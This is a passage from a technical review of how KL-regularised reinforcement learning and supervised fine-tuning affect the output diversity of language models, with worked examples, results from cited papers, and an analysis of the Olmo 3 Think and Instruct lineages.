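The penalty does not rule out a large fall in output diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, then so does q*, because e^(r/β) is never zero. The paper's conclusion that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution" is much too strong if collapse means such a fall, because the proof allows probabilities as small as one in a billion.

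The obvious alternative is to keep the reward and reverse the penalty, subtracting β · KL(q₀‖q). Setting the derivative of this objective to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1, gives

q(y) = β q₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ must be larger than the highest reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits the objective into two parts, a reward term and a term for imitating samples from the reference policy. The second part is SFT on the reference policy's own answers, and it is mass-covering. The reward term isn't, and the total does not behave like a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no fixed target exists for which maximising this objective amounts to minimising a forward KL.

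### A worked example with four answers

In an illustrative example, four answers, A to D, have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The effective number of answers is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1/0.30, or 3.33. A narrow reward gives A 2 points and the others none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer A to any other answer 88% of the time. A broad reward gives A, B and C 1 point each and D none, so people would have no preference among A, B and C but would choose each of them over D 73% of the time.

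With the narrow reward and β = 0.5, the reverse-KL formula multiplies A's probability by e⁴, about 54.6, before rescaling. A ends up with 0.973, and B, C and D share the rest. For the forward-KL penalty, λ has to solve 0.2/(λ − 2) + 0.3/λ = 1, which gives λ = 2.23 and leaves A with 0.866. The effective numbers of answers at the optimum are:

| Reward for A, B, C, D | β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
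|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Narrow (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| Broad (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.88 | 2.98 |
| Broad (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 3.14 | 3.17 |

At β = 0.5, switching from the narrow reward to the broad one adds about 1.8 effective answers under reverse KL. Switching from reverse to forward KL adds only 0.26 with the narrow reward and 0.10 with the broad one. Raising β to 2 adds 1.1 with the narrow reward. Penalty strength is therefore a third factor, alongside the data and the form of the objective, and here it matters more than the direction of the KL. If a comparison of two objectives uses a different β for each, the result may mostly reflect the difference in β.

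As the penalty strength β grows, diversity in every row approaches the reference policy's 3.33. As β shrinks towards zero, diversity goes to 1 under the narrow reward, whichever penalty the developer uses, and to 2.79 under the broad reward, the reference policy's diversity among A, B and C alone. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL term only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

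A broad reward can't make up for a narrow reference policy. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.97 and the other three answers 0.01 each, its effective number of answers is 1.06. Training with the broad reward at β = 0.5 lowers this to 1.04 under reverse KL and 1.05 under forward KL, even though the reward rates B and C as highly as A.

In the table, the forward-KL penalty always keeps at least a little more variety than the reverse-KL penalty, but only because there are just four answers. Consider 1,000 equally likely answers, one with a reward of 2 and the rest with a reward of 0, with β still at 0.5. The reverse-KL penalty lets the favoured answer rise to a probability of 0.05, and the effective number of answers is about 279. The forward-KL penalty lets it rise to 0.75, and the effective number is about 1.8. The favoured answer is then 750 times as likely as in the reference,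 which reverse KL would penalise heavily. Forward KL depends mostly on the other answers, which are each still about a quarter as likely as before. Open-ended requests to a language model have far more than four possible answers, so this case may be the more relevant one.

### Common settings and concentrated targets

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the usual objective has a varied solution at all, supposing that training solves it perfectly. They find that it often doesn't. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers' probabilities at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

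log [q*(a)/q*(b)] = log [q₀(a)/q₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

This formula divides the reward difference between two answers by β and exponentiates the result. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.1 higher, its probability at the optimum is e¹⁰⁰ times the other's, a factor of more than 10⁴³. A learned reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score, so with a β this small, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, or on a few that score almost identically. This happens regardless of how well the reward model's tiny score differences reflect anyone's preferences.

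When two answers have the same reward, the second term vanishes, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy for any value of β. The forward-KL penalty has the same property because answers with equal rewards have equal denominators in its formula. The standard example is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where every correct answer usually scores 1. Weakening the penalty there doesn't make an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

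If one answer scores higher and the other is more likely under the reference policy, which one the model favors depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens, two of them reward peaks. The first peak had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017, and the second had a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.0026. The formula gives them equal probability at β ≈ 0.132, and the simulated model did switch from favoring the first peak to favoring the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The two peaks are close to balanced only in a narrow range of β. With these numbers, the formula makes the second peak 0.8 times as likely as the first at β = 0.15 and 1.8 times as likely at 0.10, but about 10¹⁰ times as likely at 0.01.

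The phrase "designed to mode collapse" in the paper's title fairly describes weak penalties combined with unequal rewards, but it is broader than this analysis supports. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the reference policy's mixture of correct answers. It is therefore concentrated only if that mixture already was, in which case the narrowness comes from earlier training. GX-Chen and colleagues include this in their own condition for collapse, which requires correct answers to have vastly different reference probabilities.

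Their remedy changes the reward and leaves the divergence alone. It takes z, the answer that the reference policy favours most among those scoring above some threshold, and gives every other good answer y the reward r(z) + β log [q₀(z)/q₀(y)]. The added term exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for z over y. In the four-answer example, with the broad reward and β = 0.5, the rewards become 1, 1.14, 1.35 and 0. A, B and C then each have a probability of 0.33, and the effective number rises from 2.88 to 3.07. An objective can therefore create variety that the reference policy lacked, provided that the reward is designed to favour it and the model finds the rarer answers during training.

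GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary rewards, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one number. With the modified rewards, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but apparently some settled on 2. The optimum keeps the starting ratio between the two numbers, so it can't explain a run that settles on 2, and chance during training must have played some part.

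The results on a more realistic task were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The starting model averaged 4.01. The average was 3.96 after training with GRPO, 4.14 with the modified reward and a reverse-KL penalty, and 4.62 with the modified reward and a forward-KL penalty, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Average semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 in every trained model, including those with the modified reward. Theory about the optimum may be a poor guide to a run that stops long before reaching it, and in a task like this nobody knows which answers should count as equally good.

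### Why the starting point matters

Dang and colleagues studied the course of training as well as its end result. They used a bandit, a simplified learning problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Their bandit has K good arms with reward 1, which stand for different correct solutions to one problem, and one bad arm with reward 0. The policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each arm.

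Without a KL penalty, every mixture of the good arms is equally good under the objective. But Dang and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough, both GRPO and REINFORCE (a basic algorithm that makes a sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward) converge to a single good arm with probability 1. An arm gains probability when it is sampled, so it is sampled more often, and in the long run one arm ends up with all the probability. Which arm this is depends partly on luck. This could explain why some Qwen runs settled on the less likely number, although those runs had a KL penalty.

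The theorem covers infinitely long training and gives no convergence rate. In the version of GRPO it covers, a batch of samples with the same reward produces no update, so learning slows down as the bad arm becomes rare. A real run could stop well before one answer takes over.

With a KL penalty towards the starting policy, by contrast, the good arms finish in the same proportions in which they started if REINFORCE converges. For example, good arms that start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 end in the ratio 4:3:2. Dang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with such a penalty preserves the diversity of the starting policy but cannot increase it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their result on equal rewards.

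The result depends on several assumptions:

- All good arms pay exactly the same. A reward that favours the rarer ones, like the modified reward above, escapes the limit.
- REINFORCE converges, which Dang and colleagues assume rather than prove. They do not extend the theorem to GRPO.
- The proof divides by each arm's final probability, so it needs every arm to keep some.
- Each arm has its own parameter, so making one answer more likely teaches the policy nothing about similar answers. In a language model, all answers share the same weights.

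The limit also applies only to the mixture of good arms, not to output diversity as a whole. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and two right answers 5% each. At β = 0.5, the optimum gives the wrong answer 0.55 and each right answer 0.23, which raises the effective number of answers from 1.23 to 2.48. Reinforcement learning doubles output diversity here because the starting policy's most common answer was wrong. Making a confidently wrong model more accurate can therefore make its outputs more varied, whereas in the more familiar case a model looks less varied after training removes scattered errors.

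In practice a model learns only from the answers it samples. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a model that counts an answer as correct only if it has sampled and checked it. They identify two biases towards answers that were already likely under the starting model. One, which they call reinforcement bias, is that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had before. They say this sharpens the distribution, but a proportional gain multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the correct answers' relative probabilities don't change.

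Their other effect, selection bias, does narrow it. In eight samples, an answer with a probability of 0.4 appears at least once 98% of the time, one with 0.1 appears 57% of the time, and one with 0.01 only 8% of the time. Correct answers that don't appear get no reward, so training treats them like wrong ones. Low starting diversity therefore has a drawback that the formula for q* leaves out, because the formula assumes that the reward of every answer is known.

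Some penalties might protect rare correct answers better than forward or reverse KL. In a bandit experiment in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty designed to preserve the reference policy's mixture of correct answers kept more of those answers than either KL penalty did at similar accuracy. That penalty is still based on the reference mixture, so it protects the starting model's diversity without adding to it.

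Dang and colleagues also provide some evidence on the effect of starting diversity in language models. They averaged the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint. The resulting model was accurate on single attempts and varied enough to do well over many. GRPO from this model reached higher accuracy with less data than GRPO from either checkpoint. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning reduces variety and can't restore it. But the averaged model was often more accurate than the late checkpoint before reinforcement learning began, and the comparison measured accuracy on single attempts, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the wider range of answers.

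## How closely supervised fine-tuning copies the diversity of its data

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence between the data and the model, so a model that fits narrow demonstrations perfectly is exactly as narrow as they are. Real models fit imperfectly, so they can be more or less diverse than their data. The possible size of this difference depends on how much divergence remains.

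### A bound on the difference

Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference in collision probability is never larger than the square root of the forward KL:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here p is the target, q is the model, and C is the collision probability, either exact or similarity-based. C is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over pairs of independent answers, so C(p) and C(q) differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of pairs). By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL between the pair distributions. That KL is twice the KL between the distributions over single answers, so C(p) and C(q) differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL.

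Suppose the KL after training is 0.04, so that the collision probabilities of the data and the model differ by at most 0.2. If the data contain two equally likely answers, their collision probability is 0.5 and the model's is at least 0.3, which gives the model at most 3.3 effective answers. The true maximum at that KL is about 2.2. If the data contain 100 equally likely answers, the bound allows the model a collision probability as high as 0.21, which is only 4.8 effective answers. But if the whole KL comes from making one answer too likely, the model still has about 75. The bound therefore ensures that a well-fitted model stays close to narrow data, but for broad data it permits far more collapse than the KL allows.

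For long texts, the bound may exclude nothing. The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and a bound of 1 on the difference between two probabilities is no restriction. The KL divergence is also measured against the population the examples came from, so a model that has memorised its examples can have a tiny training loss and still be far from that population.

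### Errors from a limited sample

The bound leaves open whether an imperfect model will be too narrow or too varied. To find out what decides this, Skobelev and colleagues imagine many models, each trained on its own sample of the same size. Let b(a) be the amount by which these models, on average, overestimate the probability of answer a, and let V be the sum of the variances of the answers' probabilities from one model to the next. If R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's, then

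average R = 1 + [ V + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a) ] / C(p)

V and the squared errors are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can be negative, because a model may give the common answers too little probability and the rarer ones too much.

A model that simply copies answer frequencies shows V at work. If three answers are equally likely and the model sees six examples, it might see them 4, 1 and 1 times, which gives a collision probability of 0.5 where the true value is 0.33. Another sample would favour a different answer, but almost every sample favours something. For such a model the average R is exactly

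1 + (N − 1)/n

where N is the effective number of answers in the target and n is the number of examples of that particular prompt. With 100 equally likely answers, 1,000 examples give a ratio of 1.1, and one example gives a ratio of 100, because the model then has a single answer. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts and doesn't obey this formula, but the formula explains why the number of responses per prompt can matter more than the size of the dataset.

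Skobelev and colleagues checked the decomposition on two artificial languages in which the probability of every next token is known. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 sample sizes. The models for the first language started from random weights, so they initially spread their probability almost evenly. After training on the smallest sample, 32,000 sequences, their output was still more varied than the language, but at most larger sample sizes it was less varied. The models for the second language had already learned to favour 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, their collision probability was about 4.5 times the language's, mostly because of variance between runs. With enough data, the models' diversity moved closer to the language's in both experiments. The experiments also differed in vocabulary and model size, so they do not isolate the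 effect of the starting point.

### Survey answers and programs written by people

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, two Gemma and two Qwen, on human answers to opinion surveys. They used two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then gave a survey question with lettered options. The model answered with one letter, so its collision probability could be calculated from its probabilities over the options, without sampling. The human collision probability was the share of pairs of respondents in the same demographic group who chose the same option.

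Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their effective number of answers was between one-third and two-thirds of the human number. They fell furthest short of human diversity on the World Values Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With the full data of up to 4.7 million answers, the median ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02.

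The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level of diversity, and fine-tuning on small samples moved it further away. On the General Social Survey, its ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to 1. A plausible reason is that the model started with about the right collision probability but the wrong answers, and became overconfident for a time while learning the right ones. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance between a model's answers and people's was at least 0.32 for every model on every survey, so for a typical question about a third of this model's probability was on the wrong options.

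The bound is also loose in the survey results. After training on the full data, the median KL for each model and survey was between 0.012 and 0.045. At those values the bound allows differences in collision probability of up to 0.11 to 0.21, but the actual median differences were between 0.018 and 0.031.

The main comparison includes people whose answers were in the training data. When Skobelev and colleagues compared the models only with respondents held out of both training and validation, the median ratios were slightly higher, between 1.03 and 1.08. The experiment shows that a model can learn how much a population disagrees about a question it has seen many people answer. It did not test whether this carries over to new questions, because the training and test questions were the same.

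The second test on human data used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on accepted Python solutions and sampled 32 programs per problem. They compared programs by their syntax trees, ignoring variable names and formatting, and scored similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another. Only programs that Python could parse entered the comparison. The median ratios below cover the same problems before and after fine-tuning:

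| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Programs that parse, before | Programs that parse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

Before fine-tuning, some models were above the human level of diversity and others below it, and afterwards they were closer to it. The evidence is clearest for Gemma-3-4B, because nearly all its programs parsed both before and after. Gemma-2-2B hardly changed. The starting figures for the Qwen models are much less reliable, especially for Qwen3.5-4B, which by default writes out reasoning before the code and had enough usable programs for only 986 of the 2,647 problems. The measured human level may be too low, because it counts several accepted revisions by one person as separate programs, and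 these are probably more alike than programs by different people.

Other researchers have modified the SFT loss to protect diversity, but Skobelev and colleagues present their results as evidence that the ordinary loss can restore it. Their experiments vary only the amount of data. Each smaller training set is a subset of the larger ones, drawn from the same population, so no model was trained on data from a deliberately narrower group of people or programs.

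### Models less varied than their training text

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that every model they tested generated less diverse text than its training data. They studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three open model families with public training text. These are pretrained models, but pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss as supervised fine-tuning.

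Wu and Farnia took short prefixes of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the two to four tokens that really came next with the tokens that the model generated. A prefix usually has only one recorded continuation, which rules out measuring variety prefix by prefix. They therefore compute the entropy of a similarity matrix for the pairs of prefix and continuation, subtract the entropy of the matrix for the prefixes alone, and take the exponential. This is a conditional version of the Vendi score, and it registers how much continuations vary among similar prefixes. With 20,000 pairs, the scores were:

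| Model | Training text | Full sampling | Nucleus sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and nucleus sampling here draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Both remove variety by design, so the fair comparison is full sampling, which draws from the model's whole distribution. With full sampling, the shortfall was 8% to 12%. With longer prefixes and continuations of up to 64 tokens, it was 1.5% to 11%, and smallest for long prefixes with short continuations. Larger OLMo and Pythia models, with up to 7 billion parameters, also fell short.

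The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Skobelev and colleagues count a model as close to the human level if its ratio is within 10% of 1. Wu and Farnia found a shortfall of about 10% under full sampling, although the two percentages are on different scales. For the respondents Skobelev and colleagues held out of training and validation, the median ratios were also all slightly on the repetitive side.

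The remaining difference probably has several causes, including the amount of relevant data. Every question and demographic group in the main survey comparison had at least 60 respondents, who chose among a few options. A web corpus seldom contains 60 continuations of the same prefix, and the number of possible continuations is enormous. Dividing the bound by C(p) also shows that the relative error in collision probability can be as large as N√KL. With a KL of 0.01, that is 0.3 for three effective answers and 30 for three hundred. A close match on surveys is therefore weak evidence of a close match on open-ended text.

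A survey model ought to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, but the variety of a web corpus includes misprints and stray fragments, and a model may be better if it leaves some of them out.

The choice of measure can also matter a great deal, because collision probability depends mostly on common answers, while entropy gives more weight to rare ones. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each, and a model keeps the common answer at 0.5 but splits the rest equally among 50 of the rare ones. The effective number of answers falls only from 3.99 to 3.92 when computed from collision probability, but from 45 to 14 when computed as the exponential of entropy. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, however, because Wu and Farnia also computed a version of their score based on squared similarities, which is closer to collision probability,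 and it still showed a shortfall of 6% to 16% under full sampling.

Decoding explains the largest gaps in the table but none of the gap under full sampling. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, could close a gap in the score without correcting the distribution. In an example from Skobelev and colleagues, a model assigns six answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, while the target probabilities are 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. A temperature of about 1.5 raises the model's effective number of answers to 4, matching the target. But the last answer still has a probability of about 0.04 instead of 0.30, because temperature never changes the order of the answers' probabilities.

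Wu and Farnia's comparison measures how much variety a model has lost by the end of pretraining. It does not vary the breadth or quantity of the training data.

### One reference answer per prompt

Most SFT datasets have a single response to each prompt. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TMS* that cross-entropy then gives no positive signal for any other valid response. They add that this does not force every model to collapse.

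When Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, its training loss fell from 1.85 to 0.04 over 5,000 steps. Its loss on held-out problems fell from 1.88 to 0.44 by step 1,000, then rose to 0.98. So the model kept fitting its training examples while it moved away from the distribution that produced them. In such a case, a low training loss does not indicate how diverse the model's outputs are.

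Khan and colleagues then sampled repeated answers from several versions of the model. Answer entropy is the entropy of the answers that a model gives to one problem:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| Ordinary SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |
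| TMS | 62.8% | 74.0% | 1.28 |

Part of the fall in entropy comes from the models making fewer mistakes. But the last three models are about equally accurate, and the SFT model's outputs vary the least. Dividing the first column by the second roughly measures how consistently each model solves the problems it can solve. By this estimate, the SFT model gets those problems right about 95% of the time, the GRPO model 86% and the starting model 78%. Ordinary SFT made the model reliable on problems it could already solve but added few new ones, so a user who can check many attempts gains little from asking again.

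Trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS) keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the targets. Khan and colleagues save ten checkpoints during an ordinary SFT run and have each one answer every training problem. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model, using the original reference as the target a quarter of the time and one of the ten saved answers otherwise. The resulting model had 50% more answer entropy than one trained with ordinary SFT, and the same accuracy on single attempts.

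This is some evidence that training on more responses per prompt preserves diversity when the loss is unchanged. However, the source of the responses also changed, because the extra ones came from the model's own earlier checkpoints. They therefore resemble what the model already tends to produce, and some are presumably wrong.

### Fine-tuning data narrower than pretraining data

More data made the survey models more varied, but in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (ICML 2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues found that their model's stories became less varied as they used more examples for SFT. Models that fitted held-out fine-tuning data better were also less varied.

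These results are consistent if SFT moves a model towards the diversity of its data, whether the model starts out more or less diverse than that data. Survey respondents' answers varied more than most of the instruction-tuned models' answers did, so fine-tuning on them made the models' answers more varied. Springer and colleagues started from pretrained models, which write very varied stories, and fine-tuned them on assistant data, which they believe is much less varied.

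Story diversity was measured by asking for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave a one-word description of each of eight attributes of every story, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The score is the entropy of the words for each attribute, averaged over the eight attributes.

Springer and colleagues also claim that the loss of diversity grows with model size. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned releases of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Story diversity rose with size in the pretrained models but fell in the instruction-tuned ones. The one exception was Llama 3 when the prompt asked for several different stories at once, in which case diversity stayed about level. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow data more closely.

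Those releases cannot pin the effect on SFT, because their developers also used preference tuning. Springer and colleagues' own models provide a cleaner test. They pretrained three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned each on the same 939,000 examples, the SFT data of the open Tulu 3 project:

| Story diversity | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
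| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

Ordinary SFT lowered the three models' scores by 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 points, from smallest model to largest. The loss did not grow steadily with size, all three models ended at about the same level, and the range of sizes is small. The evidence for the claim about scale therefore comes mainly from the released models, where SFT is only one of several possible causes.

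The last row is Springer and colleagues' remedy. It separates the choice of what to say from the way of saying it. Let z be a short list of tags that describe a response y to a prompt x, such as its topic, location and characters. If the model writes the tags before the response, its loss splits into two parts:

−log q(z | x) − log q(y | x, z)

The first part teaches the model which kinds of response to give, and the second teaches it how to write a response of a given kind. Annotation-anchored training removes the first part from the fine-tuning loss, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to copy the narrow range of topics in its data. The model must therefore already be able to choose tags before fine-tuning. To teach it this, Springer and colleagues had another model tag each passage of the pretraining text, and pretrained on the tags and passages together. Given a prompt, the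 finished model writes tags and then a matching response.

With 2.5 billion parameters, the anchored model lost about 0.26 points of diversity relative to the ordinary pretrained model, while the SFT model lost 1.68. This is the "6×" reduction in the abstract. At the smaller sizes the reduction was closer to 4× and 2×. The anchored models' average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was within about a point of the SFT models' at the two larger sizes and slightly higher at the smallest. Almost all of the added diversity came from the tags. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model had to answer without writing tags, its diversity was 7.01, only slightly higher than after ordinary SFT.

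Springer and colleagues also varied the breadth of the data while holding its quantity fixed, in the only such experiment described here. They used SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories written by GPT-4o-mini and labelled by topic and narrator persona. They drew training sets of about 200,000 stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics in one series and over 8, 12 or 23 personas in the other. Because one model wrote all the stories, neither the teacher nor the number of examples can explain a difference between the results. They fine-tuned the 2.5-billion-parameter models on each set, and the judge model labelled the topics and personas of the stories these models generated.

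Under ordinary SFT, models trained on stories with fewer topics or personas wrote stories with fewer topics or personas. This is direct evidence that narrower data make a narrower model when the loss is held fixed. The evidence covers only the two attributes that the datasets varied, and the labels somewhat overstate the data's breadth, since the five topics include both "treasure hunts" and "hidden treasures".

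Annotation-anchored models depended much less on the dataset, and for personas hardly at all. The same narrow stories produced narrow output with one training method and broader output with the other, which suggests that fine-tuning data do not set a fixed limit on diversity. But the anchored models' extra variety still came from data, namely the tagged pretraining text.

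## One training recipe with two datasets: the Olmo 3 comparison

Springer and colleagues varied the breadth of the data in one stage of fine-tuning, SFT. Developers usually follow SFT with preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which might preserve or erase any difference the SFT data created. Karouzos and colleagues could study all three stages because the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained model with the same sequence of methods but different data.

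### Three lineages from one pretrained model

The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters each. One is the pretrained model. Three belong to the Think lineage, which writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before each answer, and three to the Instruct lineage, which answers directly. Each lineage has one model from the end of SFT, one from the end of DPO and one from the end of reinforcement learning. The other six are RL-Zero models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, with rewards for maths, code, instruction following or a general mixture of tasks. They trained two of the six, one on maths and one on code, for longer.

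| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starts from | the pretrained model | the Think model after SFT |
| SFT examples | about 2.3 million, with reasoning | about 2.2 million, without reasoning |
| Writers of the responses | two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Preference pairs for DPO | about 200,000, with reasoning | about 260,000, without reasoning |
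| Reinforcement learning | a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty | the same method |

Karouzos and colleagues regard the Think data as narrow because two teachers wrote the responses. But the data are broad in the number of responses per prompt. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3*, the developers' technical report, that they paired many maths, science and code prompts with up to 16 different responses each. The datasets that repeat prompts supply 62% of the Think examples. QwQ-32B wrote most of the maths and code responses, so the variety among responses to each prompt comes mainly from one teacher.

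For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and deleted any chain of thought before measuring diversity. Their 15 tasks cover summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ, most with 500 prompts. Their main measure is mean embedding distance. They express each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance on the same task, then average over the tasks.

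### Where each lineage lost diversity

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

After SFT, the Instruct model kept 24 points more of the pretrained model's diversity than the Think model did. This gap varied widely between tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues describe it as uniform. It was 58 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was about 50 on algebra problems and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and zero on the HumanEval programming problems. It averaged 36 points over the three summarisation, three programming and four reasoning tasks.

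On the other five tasks, which are mostly open-ended, the Instruct model's lead averaged only 2 points. The model was 7 points ahead on stories and 10 ahead on PRISM, a set of conversations on contested and value-laden topics, but behind on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. So the broader data preserved little extra variety in the tasks where users are most likely to want it.

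Some of the variety that the Instruct model kept on other tasks came from poor answers. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, against 97% for the Think model. DPO then raised the Instruct model's rate to 95% and removed 53 points of diversity. The pattern was similar on XSum, another set of news articles. But on Reddit posts, the judge preferred the more varied Instruct model's summaries to the references 72% of the time, against 32% for the Think model.

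The Instruct lineage gives better evidence that data affects diversity, because its SFT started from the collapsed Think model and used the same kind of loss on a different dataset. Embedding distance rose on 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median task regained 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92% to 73%, but distance among correct answers still rose from 0.060 to 0.098. On algebra problems, that distance rose from 0.051 to 0.110.

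Karouzos and colleagues think the recovery likely came from the larger number of sources, though they add that it also reflects the dynamics of retraining a collapsed model. The new data also left out the reasoning traces, which could have changed how the model phrases its answers.

DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct model and 4 from the Think model. The proposed explanation, that the Think model had little diversity left to lose, accounts for only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the Instruct model's remaining diversity (37%, against about 11% for the Think model). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, for a collapsed model, both responses in a preference pair lie close to its usual answer and so give weak gradients. But according to Ettinger and colleagues, the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much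 weaker Qwen 3 0.6B, so the pairs may not resemble what the Think model would have written. The two lineages also trained on different pairs, which could themselves explain the difference.

In the last stage, the Think model gained 4 points of diversity and the Instruct model lost 5. Dang and colleagues' bandit result would predict narrowing in both over a long enough run, since neither had a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had reached its lowest level and so had room to explore, while the Instruct model still had diversity to lose. Each figure comes from only one training run, so changes of 4 or 5 points could be chance. The Instruct average also combines large changes in opposite directions. On GSM8K, DPO raised the model's diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning lowered it by 37.

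### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

To separate real narrowing from the removal of errors, Karouzos and colleagues compared the distance among all 16 answers, Dₐ, with the distance among the correct ones alone, D꜀, on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the fall that counts as real narrowing is

(D꜀ of the pretrained model − D꜀ of the fine-tuned model) / (Dₐ of the pretrained model − Dₐ of the fine-tuned model)

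On GSM8K, the Think model's Dₐ was 0.051 against the pretrained model's 0.172, a fall of 0.121. Its D꜀ was 0.050 against 0.135, a fall of 0.085. The share is therefore 70%. For the final models on five of the tasks, the distances among correct answers and the resulting shares are:

| Task | Pretrained | Think | Instruct | Real narrowing, Think | Real narrowing, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
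| GSM8K | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 70% | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 71% | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.145 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 71% | 60% |
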